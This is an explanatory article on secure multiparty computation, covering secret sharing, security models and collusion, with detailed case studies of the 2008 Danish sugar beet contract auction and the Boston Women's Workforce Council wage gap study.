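# Real deployments of secure multiparty computation and what they show about verifying AI

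## How parties compute on data they do not share

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The parties agree on a function, such as a sum, an average or the clearing price of an auction, and then follow a protocol, which is a fixed series of calculations and messages. At the end they know the function's value and nothing more about each other's data than that value reveals. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

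For about twenty years MPC interested mainly theorists. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) reports that in 2004 Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose system, needed more than seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. The book puts the speedup since then at more than five orders of magnitude. The first large practical use was a 2008 auction of Danish sugar beet contracts.

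Several organisations may want one answer from their combined data, but none will hand over its own because the law forbids it, the others are competitors, or nobody wants to be responsible for a leak. The UN (2023) guide to privacy technologies for statistical offices gives the example of two countries that want to reconcile their trade figures. One country's recorded exports ought to match the other's recorded imports, but neither office may show the other its individual transactions. Similarly, in AI governance, a developer might accept a check on a claim about its model but refuse to hand over the model.

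Every MPC system has three roles. Input parties supply the data, computing parties run the protocol, and result parties receive the answer. Archer, Bogdanov and colleagues (2018), in *From Keys to Databases*, point out that one organisation may hold several roles. In a private market for securities, the buyers and sellers can hold all three. A company that splits a secret key among its own machines, only to make the key harder to steal, also holds all three. When there are many input parties, they usually send their data in protected form to a few computing parties, because the work tends to grow steeply with the number of machines that must communicate. The most widely used software works best with two or three computing parties.

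### Splitting a number into shares

Data owners usually protect their data with secret sharing. The owner of a number splits it into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each computing party. The simplest version is additive. For example, suppose two firms have the private figures 42 and 35, and there are three computing parties, A, B and C. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any result. The first firm draws 17 and 58 at random, then picks 67 as the third share because 17 + 58 + 67 = 142, whose last two digits are 42. The second firm splits 35 into 80, 11 and 44 in the same way. Each computing party then adds the two shares it holds.

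| | A | B | C | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 17 | 58 | 67 | 42 |
| Shares of 35 | 80 | 11 | 44 | 35 |
| Sum of own shares | 97 | 69 | 11 | 77 |

The three parties send 97, 69 and 11 to the result party, who adds them modulo 100 and gets 77, the correct total. No computing party has seen either input. Even if A and B combine their shares of the first firm's input, they learn only that those shares add up to 75. The missing share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the secret could also be any number in that range. More computing power would not help them, because their shares contain no information about the secret.

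Addition takes little communication because each party works alone on the shares it already has. With a thousand firms instead of two, A would add a thousand shares and still send a single number.

Multiplication is harder. The product of the two inputs is (17 + 58 + 67) × (80 + 11 + 44), which expands into nine smaller products. A can compute 17 × 80 alone, B can compute 58 × 11, and C can compute 67 × 44. The other six, such as A's 17 times B's 11, combine shares held by different parties. The three local products add up to 46 modulo 100, but the correct answer is 42 × 35, which is 70 modulo 100. To get the missing 24, the parties have to exchange messages without showing each other their shares.

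The standard method, which De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out in a survey of MPC protocols, relies on a supply of random numbers prepared in advance. The parties hold shares of two random values *a* and *b* that none of them knows, and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they jointly reveal the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*. Both look random, since *a* and *b* are random. Then

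*xy* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*.

Since *d* and *e* are now public and the parties already hold shares of *a*, *b* and *c*, each party can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own. Suppose *a* is 30 and *b* is 12, so that *c* is 60 modulo 100. The parties reveal *d* = 12 and *e* = 23. The four terms are then 76, 44, 90 and 60, which add up to 270. This is 70 modulo 100, the correct product. Each multiplication uses up one triple and requires a round of messages.

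Comparing two numbers takes even more work, because their shares do not show which is larger. The 67 that C holds for the first firm does not reveal whether 42 is big or small. The usual approach is to convert the hidden numbers into hidden binary digits and compare those, which takes many operations that require the parties to exchange messages. According to the UN guide, one can predict a protocol's running time quite accurately from its communication alone. A sum over thousands of companies is therefore easy to compute, sorting a list is harder, and running an AI model is far harder still because it performs enormous numbers of multiplications for each answer.

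With additive sharing, the data are lost if one computing party loses its shares. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) had already solved this problem with a scheme in which any *k* of *n* shares recover the secret and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing. The scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. To share 42 so that any two of three parties can recover it, the owner picks a random slope, say 17, and hands out the heights of the line 42 + 17*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, and 101 would work here. Any two parties can draw the line and read off 42 where *x* is zero. One party alone has a single point, and a line through that point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests"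 who must cooperate. The parties can still add two shared values by each adding its own shares. If they multiply their shares instead, the results lie on a curve of twice the degree, which takes more parties to determine, so they have to exchange messages to reduce the degree.

Some systems use garbled circuits, Yao's method for two parties, instead of shares. One party encrypts the whole calculation as a network of logic gates, and the other works through the gates without learning the values that pass between them. This takes few rounds of messages, but the messages are large. In the implementation that De Viti and colleagues tested, each bit of the calculation became a 128-bit value.

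### Who might cheat, and how

*An Introduction to Multi-Party Computation* (Keller, 2025) names two central questions about any protocol: how many parties are honest, and whether the dishonest ones still follow the rules.

Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) calls it a rather weak model that is often insufficient today. It still rules out accidental leaks, and it suits organisations that trust each other to run the agreed software but would rather not hold each other's data. It does not protect against sabotage. If C in the example reports 21 instead of 11, the result is 87 and nobody can tell that it is wrong.

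Malicious security protects against parties that depart from the protocol in any way. One common technique attaches a tag to every shared value. The parties hold shares of both the value *x* and its tag *αx*, where *α* is a secret number that none of them knows. A party that shifts *x* by 10 would have to shift the tag by 10*α* to match, and it cannot do that without guessing *α*. If the tag does not match when the parties open the result, they stop. To test the random triples they prepared, they also have to open some and throw those away. Lindell also describes a compromise called covert security, under which a cheat may succeed but runs a known risk of detection. It suits settings where getting caught has serious consequences.

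How many parties are corrupt matters as much as how they behave. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the computing parties are corrupt, so with three parties at most one may be. Protocols that assume this are simpler and faster, and they can ensure that the honest parties always get their result. Other protocols keep the data private even if all parties but one are corrupt, but they cannot guarantee that everyone gets the result, because a cheating party may see it and quit before the others do. Archer and colleagues estimate that a computation usually takes at least ten times as long with two mutually distrustful parties and protection against active cheating as it does with three parties, an honest majority and semi-honest security. Seven years later, De Viti and colleagues still list overhead, "especially in the malicious setting", as one of the two main reasons why MPC remains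 rare in practice. The other is the difficulty of choosing among so many protocols.

All of these guarantees hold only if the number of colluding parties stays below a limit. Computing parties collude when they pool their shares to recover data that the protocol was meant to hide. If enough of them do this, the protocol no longer protects the data. They need not leave a trace, because two servers can swap files outside the protocol. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main difference between MPC and ordinary encryption is that MPC's security depends mostly on the assumption that certain organisations will not work together.

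That assumption can fail for practical reasons. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes a system that an Estonian association of technology companies used in 2011 to compare its members' finances. Three member companies each hosted one of the three servers, but for lack of resources the same person administered all of them. That person could in principle have reconstructed the original figures, so the members were in practice trusting one administrator. One remedy is for the input parties to do the computing themselves, with a protocol that can be broken only if all of them collude. Each party then needs to trust only itself, but this requires the slower kind of protocol.

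### What the protocol leaves open

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary helper who is perfectly honest. Everyone sends the helper their data, and the helper computes the function and returns only the result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than they could with the helper. This definition lets non-specialists reason about the helper and ignore the cryptography. The guarantee does not cover anything that even the helper could not prevent.

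MPC does not ensure input authenticity, meaning that the data entered into a computation are true. Lindell gives the example of two people who want to know which of them earns more. Either can enter the largest number the system accepts, follow every later step faithfully, and appear to earn more. Malicious security does not prevent this, because its formal definition treats whatever value the cheat effectively entered as that party's input and requires a correct calculation from there. The parties can require inputs to carry a digital signature, from an employer for instance, and check it inside the protocol. This requires extra computation, and the parties must still trust that the employer signed a true figure.

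Another problem is output leakage, which is whatever someone can infer about the private inputs from the result that everyone agreed to release. In the worked example, once the total of 77 is public, the firm that entered 42 can subtract its own figure and learn that the other entered 35. The shares therefore don't hide the figure from the party most likely to want it. This inference is harder with more participants, but repeating the computation can make it possible again. If ten firms compute a total one month and nine of them repeat it the next with unchanged figures, the difference between the two totals is the tenth firm's number.

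The parties may also have agreed on the wrong function. With a suitable protocol, MPC can assure them that the program that ran was the one they chose, but they must settle beforehand, by other means, whether that program answers their question and whether it should run at all. Evans and colleagues count this among the difficulties of deployment, because the officials who decide whether to release sensitive data must judge what taking part would expose, usually without training in cryptography.

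### Other ways to protect data

The simplest alternative to MPC is a trusted third party, such as an accountant or a statistics office, that collects everyone's data and announces the answer. It is cheap, can compute anything, and can spot absurd entries, which is harder when nobody sees the data. But it must hold everyone's data. The UN guide sets this option aside because the law bars most national statistical offices from giving sensitive data to any third party.

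A secure hardware box, or trusted execution environment, replaces the third party with a sealed area of a processor that computes on the data and attests to which program it ran. It is more flexible than MPC, but the parties have to trust the manufacturer.

Differential privacy limits output leakage by adding a measured amount of random noise to the result, so that nobody can infer much about any one person from it. It does not protect the calculation itself, but it combines well with cryptography that does. The US standards institute NIST explains that cryptography can compute the noisy answer without any party seeing the raw data.

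A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others that a statement about its secret data is true, for example that a hidden number is below some limit, without revealing anything else. The party making the claim holds the data, whereas MPC typically answers a question about data held by several parties. Fabianek and colleagues describe systems that combine the two, so that outsiders can check a result even if every computing party was corrupt.

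### Whether the cooperation would have happened anyway

Given these alternatives, a project that used MPC did not necessarily need it. Evans and colleagues believe that most deployments did. They say organisations seldom add MPC to a project that was already viable, and instead use it for things "which otherwise would not be possible" because of privacy law, mistrust or the value of the data. That is plausible, but most of the people who make this argument design MPC systems for a living. Lindell ran a company that sold MPC products when he wrote his review, and several of Archer's co-authors worked for such companies.

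The Estonian technology association may not have needed MPC. It used MPC to collect its members' figures twice in 2011, but its board then decided that it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. The two protected rounds may have built the confidence needed for that switch, but it seems at least as likely that the members would have shared their figures without MPC from the start.

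The counterfactual test for any deployment is whether the parties would have cooperated without MPC. A law against pooling the data is strong evidence that they would not have, and so is a record that they refused to share it before anyone offered them MPC. A participant's later remark that the cryptography was reassuring is weaker evidence, because an accountant bound by contract might have reassured them just as well. The best evidence may be what the parties did when they could choose again, but few projects have run long enough to provide it.

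## The Danish sugar beet auction

The sugar beet auction of 2008 solved a farming problem. A Danish farmer who wanted to sell sugar beet needed a contract with Danisco, the country's only sugar producer. Each contract set a quantity and was tied to a particular piece of land. According to *Strukturordningen for sukkerroer* (2003), a decision by the Danish competition authority, Konkurrencestyrelsen, about 6,000 farmers grew beet for Danisco. Under the company's agreement with the growers' association, Danske Sukkerroedyrkere (DKS), they normally could not sell a contract without selling the land. Production therefore stayed where it had been, even if another farm had higher yields or was closer to a factory.

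The EU then cut its support for sugar in a reform that ran from 2006 to 2009. The reform lowered the price of white sugar by 36% and of beet by about 40%, according to *SIMAP kontraktbørs*, an account by Bogetoft, Damgaard and the other economists and cryptographers who built the auction. Danisco closed one of its three Danish factories, and many nearby growers wanted to sell their contracts as a result. At the new prices, the industry could maintain its output only if contracts moved to the farms with the lowest costs, and Danisco and DKS let growers trade contracts more freely in their agreement for 2006 to 2010.

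Pagter recalls in *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business* that farmers had until then traded in pairs, finding each other through newspaper advertisements and personal contacts. With about 3,000 potential buyers and sellers, nobody could tell what a contract was worth. A national exchange would solve this, but it needed an operator.

### Why nobody could be the auctioneer

Farmers had good reason not to show their bids to Danisco, the obvious candidate to run the auction. A bid reveals how much a farmer expects to earn from beet. Danisco regularly renegotiated prices with the same farmers, and a farmer who had offered a lot for extra contracts could evidently accept a lower beet price. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen et al., 2009), the team's main technical paper, points out that fear of misuse alone could have changed how farmers bid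 and spoiled the result, even if Danisco never looked at the bids.

DKS could not run the auction without Danisco either. The company kept the record of how much each farmer was entitled to deliver and adjusted it when the EU changed its quotas. Some farmers also owed Danisco money and had pledged their contracts as security, so the company had a direct interest in who sold what.

The usual solution would have been to hire a consultancy as a neutral auctioneer. The team says this would have been very expensive, and Danisco and DKS would still have had to agree on the consultancy's security rules: who could see the bids, when, and who would be liable if they leaked. Because the two sides had conflicting interests, the team thought these talks could have dragged on and perhaps stopped the project.

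Instead, three parties jointly played the auctioneer: Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the publicly funded research project to which the team belonged.

### Finding one price for everyone

The exchange was a double auction, in which many buyers and sellers bid at the same time and all trades take place at one price. Each buyer states how much they would buy at every possible price, and each seller states how much they would sell. The auctioneer adds up the bids and looks for the price at which demand equals supply.

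The table shows quantities in tons for an invented market with five farmers. Hansen's bid is adapted from an example in the team's Danish account. He wants 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner a ton or less, and 300 tons if it is 400 or less.

| | 200 kr. | 400 kr. | 600 kr. | 800 kr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen would buy | 300 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Jensen would buy | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| **Total demand** | 500 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
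| Olsen would sell | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Madsen would sell | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Petersen would sell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| **Total supply** | 0 | 150 | 300 | 500 |

The market clears at 600 kroner. Hansen buys 100 tons and Jensen 200, Olsen and Madsen sell 150 each, and Petersen keeps his contract. The auctioneer needs the totals to find the price, and then the column for 600 kroner to settle the trades. The other columns contain information the farmers wanted to hide, such as Olsen's willingness to accept 400.

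### From the farmer's computer to the clearing price

The real auction had 4,000 possible prices. A farmer could enter up to five buying offers, plus a minimum price for each contract they might sell. A small program in the web browser turned these into lists of 4,000 quantities, one for each price. It also prepared the lists for Shamir secret sharing, with two of the three computing parties needed to recover a number.

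Sending three encrypted shares of every quantity would have at least tripled the data, so the team used a more compact method. The farmer's program picked three short random keys and used each to generate a stream of 4,000 random-looking numbers, called masks. It added one mask from each stream to each quantity, then sent the masked list along with the keys, encrypted so that each server could read all but one, with a different key hidden from each server. Each server then used its two keys to remove as much of the masking as it could, which left it with its share.

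For example, suppose the quantity is 42 and the masks are 10, 20 and 30, so the farmer sends 102. Server *a* multiplies the masks by 1 − *a*, 1 − *a*/2 and 1 − *a*/3 and subtracts the results from 102. The first server multiplies the first mask by zero, so it does not need that mask, which it cannot read. It subtracts half of 20 and two thirds of 30, which leaves 72. The second server gets 102 and the third gets 132. These are the values of the line 42 + 30*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, as Shamir's scheme requires. The real system did this arithmetic modulo a 65-bit prime.

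After bidding closed, the computation had three stages.

1. Each server added up its shares of all the buying bids at each price, and did the same for the selling bids. This gave the servers shares of total demand and total supply at all 4,000 prices.
2. The servers searched for the clearing price by repeated halving. They compared demand with supply at the middle price. If demand was larger, the clearing price had to be higher, so they moved to the middle of the upper half, and otherwise to the middle of the lower half. Since 4,000 is a little less than 2 multiplied by itself twelve times, about 12 comparisons were enough.
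3. They opened the quantity that each bidder had offered to buy or sell at the clearing price, and left the rest of the bids hidden.

The comparisons were the hard part. To compare demand with supply at a given price, the servers created a random number that none of them knew and held its binary digits in shares. They used this number to disguise the difference between demand and supply, then revealed the disguised difference. From that and the shared digits, they computed a single digit that showed whether the real difference was positive or negative. The team improved an earlier method, cutting the rounds of messages for each comparison from more than a hundred to fewer than ten.

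All three parties saw the outcome of every comparison, but these outcomes revealed nothing beyond the public clearing price, which already implies that demand exceeded supply at lower prices and fell short at higher ones. The opened quantities did reveal a little more. In the example, Olsen's sale shows that he would accept 600 kroner, but not that he would have accepted 400. Danisco needed to know who had bought and sold anyway, so that it could change their contracts.

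Quantities came in fixed units, so supply and demand seldom matched exactly. The real program therefore found the prices just above and below the crossing point, opened the few bids that could settle the difference, and applied rules the parties had agreed on beforehand.

### The auction of January 2008

Farmers could bid from 17 December 2007 to 7 January 2008, and 1,229 of them did. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) puts the number of bids at about 2,400, since a farmer could bid both to buy and to sell. On 14 January, the representatives of Danisco, DKS and SIMAP each plugged in a USB stick holding their secret key and typed a password. Their three Dell laptops, connected by a local network, then computed the price.

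The technical paper gives no running time for the real auction. The team had told farmers what it would compute from their bids, and did not think it right to compute anything else, even a timing. Instead, it timed the same laptops on random bids. Two members of the team later wrote in the magazine ERCIM News that the real auction's computation took about thirty minutes. The servers spent most of that time decrypting about nine million numbers, and little on the comparisons.

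Farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. If these are tons of sugar, the unit in which farmers bid, they amount to about a twentieth of the 500,000 tons that Danisco's Danish factories produced each year around 2003.

The technical paper also states that no single party had access to the bids at any time, but this cannot be true of bids submitted on paper. In a 2007 newsletter to growers, *Kontraktbørs for sukkerroekontrakter*, Danisco Sugar told farmers without an online account to fill in a paper form and post it in an enclosed envelope. It asked them to do so early because someone had to type the bids in, and that person could read them before they were encrypted. Most farmers bid from their own computers, so this affected a minority.

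The team surveyed farmers online after they had submitted their bids. Of those who answered, 78% agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, 18% did not know and 3% disagreed. The confidentiality on offer satisfied 86%, and 81% said the exchange made it easy to trade contracts. The survey covered only farmers who had bid, so it missed any who stayed away because they distrusted the system. The team warns against reading the answers as support for MPC, since most farmers would have had no idea what it was. The answers do show that farmers cared about secrecy, and the team had little doubt that this included secrecy from Danisco.

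### Choosing not to know

The system had only semi-honest security, so any of the three parties could have distorted the price by departing from the protocol. Bogetoft and colleagues accepted this for two reasons. None of the parties seriously suspected that another would sabotage the auction, and none wanted to hold the bids, because whoever stored them would be responsible for any leak. Semi-honest security was enough to let each party "choose not to know" the sensitive data. Besides keeping the farmers' bids from Danisco, as the farmers wanted, this spared Danisco and DKS the responsibility of holding them. In interviews, decision makers at both organisations said it had also made the security policy easy to explain to farmers.

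The choice seems reasonable for this auction. Danisco was neither buying nor selling contracts, and DKS represented farmers on both sides, so neither had an obvious reason to push the price up or down. Reading the bids would have been more tempting, and any two of the three parties could have done that by pooling their shares. A farmer's bid was hidden from Danisco as long as neither DKS nor the researchers helped it, and DKS, as the farmers' own association, had little reason to help.

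The team also left out protection against farmers tampering with the bidding program. The technical paper describes a version in which the servers check that every bid has the right form, but that version has to compute with larger numbers and runs more slowly. To cheat, a farmer would have had to reverse-engineer the program and write a replacement that the web server accepted. The team judged this unlikely and noted that a malformed bid, such as one offering to buy more as the price rises, could not have helped the bidder.

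A simpler scheme could have hidden the farmers' names. One party would collect the encrypted bids, shuffle them and pass them to a second party, who would decrypt them without knowing whose they were. But the second party would see how much farmers as a group would buy or sell at every price, and a monopolist could use this, for example, to decide what to charge for extra processing capacity. The team could not say how much that mattered in practice, and it preferred full MPC because it avoided the question.

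The team objects to using a secure hardware box instead of MPC, even if nobody can break the box open. The box would still hold every bid in readable form, and somebody would have to install, administer, update and back it up. The parties would need to agree on who does this and under what rules, as they would for an ordinary server. The box would also give outside attackers a single target. The team would rather see each party use secure hardware to protect its own part of an MPC system.

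This argument is strong on responsibility for the data but weaker on software. MPC removed the need to agree on a keeper for the bids, but Danisco and DKS still had to trust the researchers to have written the program on all three laptops honestly and correctly. A modern hardware box can at least attest to which program it is running.

### Why a false bid is costly

No one checked whether the bids were true, and for the most part no one needed to, because a bid was an offer that bound the farmer who made it. A buyer whose offer met the clearing price received an invoice from DKS, and a seller whose minimum was at or below that price gave up the contract. Because the contracts ran for two years, a seller who asked for too much and found no other buyer by 15 January had to grow the beets or risk a claim for damages.

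Suppose 100 tons are worth 700 kroner a ton to Hansen. If he bids 900 and the price is 800, he must buy at 800 and loses 10,000 kroner. If he bids 500 and the price is 600, he misses a purchase that would have gained him 10,000. Bidding 700 avoids both mistakes. Danisco Sugar gave growers much the same advice. It told buyers to offer the most they would pay, and sellers to ask a price low enough that they would be content to grow the beets if nobody met it. Farmers who were determined not to grow beets in 2008 could ask for as little as one krone a ton.

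Bidding honestly is a farmer's best strategy only if their own bid barely affects the price. The team argues in its Danish account that honest bidding is best even with few participants. That seems too strong, because a bidder whose offer happens to set the price can gain by misreporting what they would accept. With 1,229 bidders, any one farmer was unlikely to be in that position.

The auction avoided giving farmers a reason to enter false figures, because they had to trade on the figures they entered. If the exchange had instead asked them to report a fact, such as their production costs, and given the contracts to whoever reported the lowest, every farmer who wanted more contracts would have had a reason to understate their costs. MPC would have processed the false figures in the same way as true ones.

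The auction did depend on sellers really holding the contracts they offered, which MPC could not establish. This was the one claim a farmer might have gained by inventing, but Danisco could verify it from its own records because it was the other party to every contract. Danisco printed the contract quantities on the paper forms and showed them on the website.

### Whether the exchange needed MPC

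Pomcor's *Trip Report*, on a meeting about cryptography at NIST, notes that the auction had taken place every year since 2008. Partisia, which members of the team founded to sell MPC, writes that the auction ran every year until 2015, "when it was no longer needed", but does not explain why.

The farmers' gains are harder to establish. *Reallocating sugar beet contracts* (Bogetoft, Boye and colleagues, 2007), which predates the auction, estimated that an efficient reallocation could more than double their combined profit. It modelled the effect of moving production to more efficient farms, allowing for factory capacity, transport costs and other crops, but assumed the old EU prices. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (2012), a later article on the exchange, calls it a successful project that solved a real problem, but its abstract mentions no measured change in profits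 or costs. The trades presumably helped both sides, since nobody had to accept a price worse than their own bid, but the size of the benefit remains a forecast.

It is unclear whether Danisco and DKS would have set up an exchange without MPC. Bogetoft and colleagues write that the chance of a cheap electronic exchange, "secure or not", was certainly a major reason for the two organisations to take part, and that they believe security "also played a role". The exchange was cheap partly because a research council paid for the work. The team concedes that a consultancy could look expensive simply because the researchers worked for free, but adds that later auctions could reuse the same system. The researchers also had their own reasons to use MPC. One of Pagter's slides says the collaboration began when economists who needed a trusted planner met "cryptographers looking for a problem".

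Two precedents suggest that an exchange was possible without secure multiparty computation. Danish dairy farmers already traded milk quotas through a similar sealed-bid auction, which both Danisco and the team used to explain the new exchange. Danisco and DKS had also agreed a one-off scheme for trading beet contracts in 2002, with fixed prices and no cryptography. It gave farmers in some regions the first chance to buy, farmers elsewhere complained, and in 2003 the competition authority ordered the two organisations to drop it. The objection was to unequal treatment and did not involve confidentiality. However, neither precedent closely matches the 2008 auction. Because the 2002 scheme used fixed prices, farmers did not have to reveal what a contract was worth to them, and the team's accounts do not suggest that the milk exchange had a monopolist like Danisco among its organisers.

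The evidence that MPC was necessary is weaker. No law prevented a trusted auctioneer from collecting the bids, and the team describes no failed attempt at a conventional auction. The team believes that talks over a security policy might have stopped the project, but this was never tested. Eight years of use show that the participants were content with MPC, but once the system existed, replacing it would have cost money. Farmers stood to lose so much without a national exchange that one would probably have been set up even without MPC. MPC likely made the exchange easier to agree on, and it kept most farmers' bids away from Danisco, which a conventional auction involving Danisco might not have done.

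## The Boston wage gap study

In 2013 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, set up a task force on women at work. The next year his successor, Marty Walsh, created the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers. The council wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay directly from payrolls. In *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, Wojtanik quotes the council's director, Kim Borman, who says the drawback of census figures is that employees report their own pay, typically from memory. Employers who joined signed the 100% Talent Compact, which included a pledge to report their pay data anonymously, by sex, ethnicity and job level.

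More than a hundred employers backed the plan, but it stalled because nobody would hold the data. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017), in *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics*, explain that no single organisation would accept liability for a leak or loss. The council had first enlisted a major local university to carry out the study, but it also refused. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study based on interviews with the people who ran the project, reports that employers supported the aim but worried that sharing payrolls would expose them to legal and commercial risks. A lawyer preparing an equal pay claim, for example, could use a table showing that a company pays women less than men at the same level.

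The council's former director, Christina Knowles, said the council spent more than a year consulting experts around the world "in fruitless pursuit" of a way to collect the data confidentially. Researchers at Boston University, who already worked with the city, heard about the problem and proposed MPC.

### Adding up pay behind masks

To calculate the averages and the gaps, the council needed only the total pay and the number of people in each group, summed across all employers. Because the Boston protocol only had to compute sums, it is much simpler than the protocol for the Danish auction, which had to compare hidden numbers.

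Suppose two employers have pay totals of 500 and 700 for some group of staff. Each employer's web browser picks a large random mask and adds it to its total.

| | First employer | Second employer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay total | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Mask | 8,213 | 1,904 | 10,117 |
| Masked figure | 8,713 | 2,604 | 11,317 |

One party receives the masked figures and adds them to get 11,317. Another receives the masks and adds them to get 10,117. The difference is 1,200, the correct total, and neither party has seen the 500 or the 700. This is additive secret sharing with two shares, except that the parties subtract at the end instead of adding. The real system did this arithmetic modulo 2^64. With ordinary addition, the party that received the masked figure 8,713 would have learned that the first employer's total was no higher than that.

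*Secure MPC for Analytics as a Web Application*, by Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, describes each party's role. The employers supplied the figures. Boston University ran the server that collected the masked figures and added them up. The council added up the masks, subtracted their sum from the masked total, and was the only party to receive the result. It did not need a server of its own. At the start of a round, it created a pair of encryption keys and published one. Each employer's browser used this public key to encrypt the mask, then sent the encrypted mask and the masked figure to the university's server. When the round closed, the council downloaded the encrypted masks and the masked total and finished the calculation in a browser. The university rented its server from Amazon, which could see no more than the university could.

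Mayank Varia, one of the designers, explains the idea with ten people in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first adds a secret random number to their salary and whispers the result to the next person, who adds their own salary and passes it on. When the number returns to the first person, they subtract the random number to get the total. The team could not use this version in Boston because every employer would have had to run software for hours or days and pass data along in sequence, and one employer's mistake would have forced everyone to start again. The team used a central server instead, so employers could submit at any time during the round, and a corrected submission replaced the old one.

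The protocol had only two computing parties, so they could easily have defeated it by colluding. If the university had shown the council the figure of 8,713, the council could have subtracted the first employer's mask and recovered the original figure, 500. The council could also have given its private key to the university, whose server stored the encrypted masks next to the masked figures. With that key, the university could have unmasked every employer's submission. A thief who copied the server's files and stole the key could also have unmasked them.

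Employers also had to trust the web page, since it handled their figures before masking them. Bestavros and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations supplying and using the software could have altered it to leak secrets. They published the source code so outsiders could audit it, though an employer would still have had to check that the page in its browser matched the published code.

### Why the operators preferred not to look

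The designers settled for semi-honest security, assuming no collusion, mainly for legal reasons. If the council had learned an employer's figures by cheating, it could have been drawn into lawsuits, the liability that had scared off everyone else. By following the protocol, it avoided learning the data and could say that it had followed good practice. The university had the same interest in following the protocol, and it also depended on a reputation for integrity. Bestavros and colleagues add that contracts can forbid collusion and impose civil penalties for it.

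The Danish organisers also did not want to hold the farmers' bids, but the motive was stronger in Boston. Danisco had a commercial use for the bids, whereas the council wanted a citywide average and had little use for any one company's payroll. The council also relied on employers' goodwill, which it would have lost by exposing one of them.

These incentives work only if a cheat expects to be found out, and collusion may leave no trace. The separation between the council and Boston University has also become less clear, because by 2025 the council was based at the university. The council's staff and the university's researchers can still keep their keys and files apart, but an employer worried about collusion might reasonably want the second party to be an outsider. Boston University's 2025 article *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* says the masks go to "an independent third party"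 but does not name it.

### Two years of explaining

Persuading people to use the computation took nearly two years, although running it took almost no time. The team met lawyers, technology chiefs and personnel executives from the main employers, along with social scientists and city councillors. Using only whiteboards and slides, they taught secret sharing by hand and explained how the software would carry it out. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that this work with participants took more resources than the technology did, and that the council and the university still run training sessions.

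The team rejected more powerful MPC software because executives and lawyers had to understand the protocol well enough to approve it. Many companies also had firewalls, old computers or rules against installing programs, so the system ran in an ordinary browser. It looked like a spreadsheet, and staff could paste their figures into it.

Because the system was simple, the council had to decide exactly what to ask before a round opened, and could not add a question once employers had begun to submit. A round usually lasts about two weeks. The university provided its engineers at a reduced cost, so another city that copied the project might pay more.

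After the first rounds, the team reviewed the page against known principles of interface design and built an improved version. Website owners normally test such changes with tracking tools that record what each visitor does, but on this site those records could have undermined the promise of confidentiality. Qin, Lapets and colleagues (2019), in *From usability to secure computing and back again*, therefore collected the usage data under MPC as well and used them to compare the two versions. This let the team study how people used the page overall without tracking any individual employer's staff.

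### What the rounds found

Between 40 and 70 employers took part in each of the first two rounds, in 2015 and 2016. The 2017 round covered 114 employers and 166,705 employees, about 16% of the workforce of Greater Boston. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that for each dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The overall gap was larger than the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated.

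The latest published round used data from 2025. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) puts the average gap between men and women at 12 cents on the dollar, down from 21 cents in 2023 and 30 in 2021. With bonuses and other performance pay included, the gap is 18 cents. The gap between white employees and employees of colour grew from 27 cents to 31 between 2023 and 2025.

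The fall in the gender gap is only partly encouraging. More women held senior posts, but men's pay also dropped while women's stayed about the same, and men's average performance pay fell by 40%. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the figures, said the data did not show why. Part of the change may reflect which employers took part. The 2025 round covered 101 organisations and 125,000 employees, about 11% of the area's workforce, down from 17% in 2023. If a few firms with very high male bonuses dropped out, the measured gap would shrink even if nobody's pay changed.

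The gap is also a crude measure. *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it’s complicated* (2025), a news report on the round, explains that the council divides one group's average pay by another's. The result therefore depends both on who holds which job and on whether people in the same job earn the same. The report also mentions that the council used figures only for industries with at least five participating companies, a kind of rule that limits output leakage.

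According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, each participating employer privately learns how it ranks against the others, without learning who they are. Despite this benefit, only 101 organisations supplied data in 2025, though more than 250 employers had signed the compact by 2023. MPC made it possible to collect the data, but many employers that had pledged to report still did not.

### Errors that nobody could see

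Nothing in the protocol stopped an employer from entering wrong figures. If the second employer in the example had typed 7,000 instead of 700, the server would have received 8,904 instead of 2,604, which looks just as random. The total would have been 7,500, and nobody could have traced the mistake to its source.

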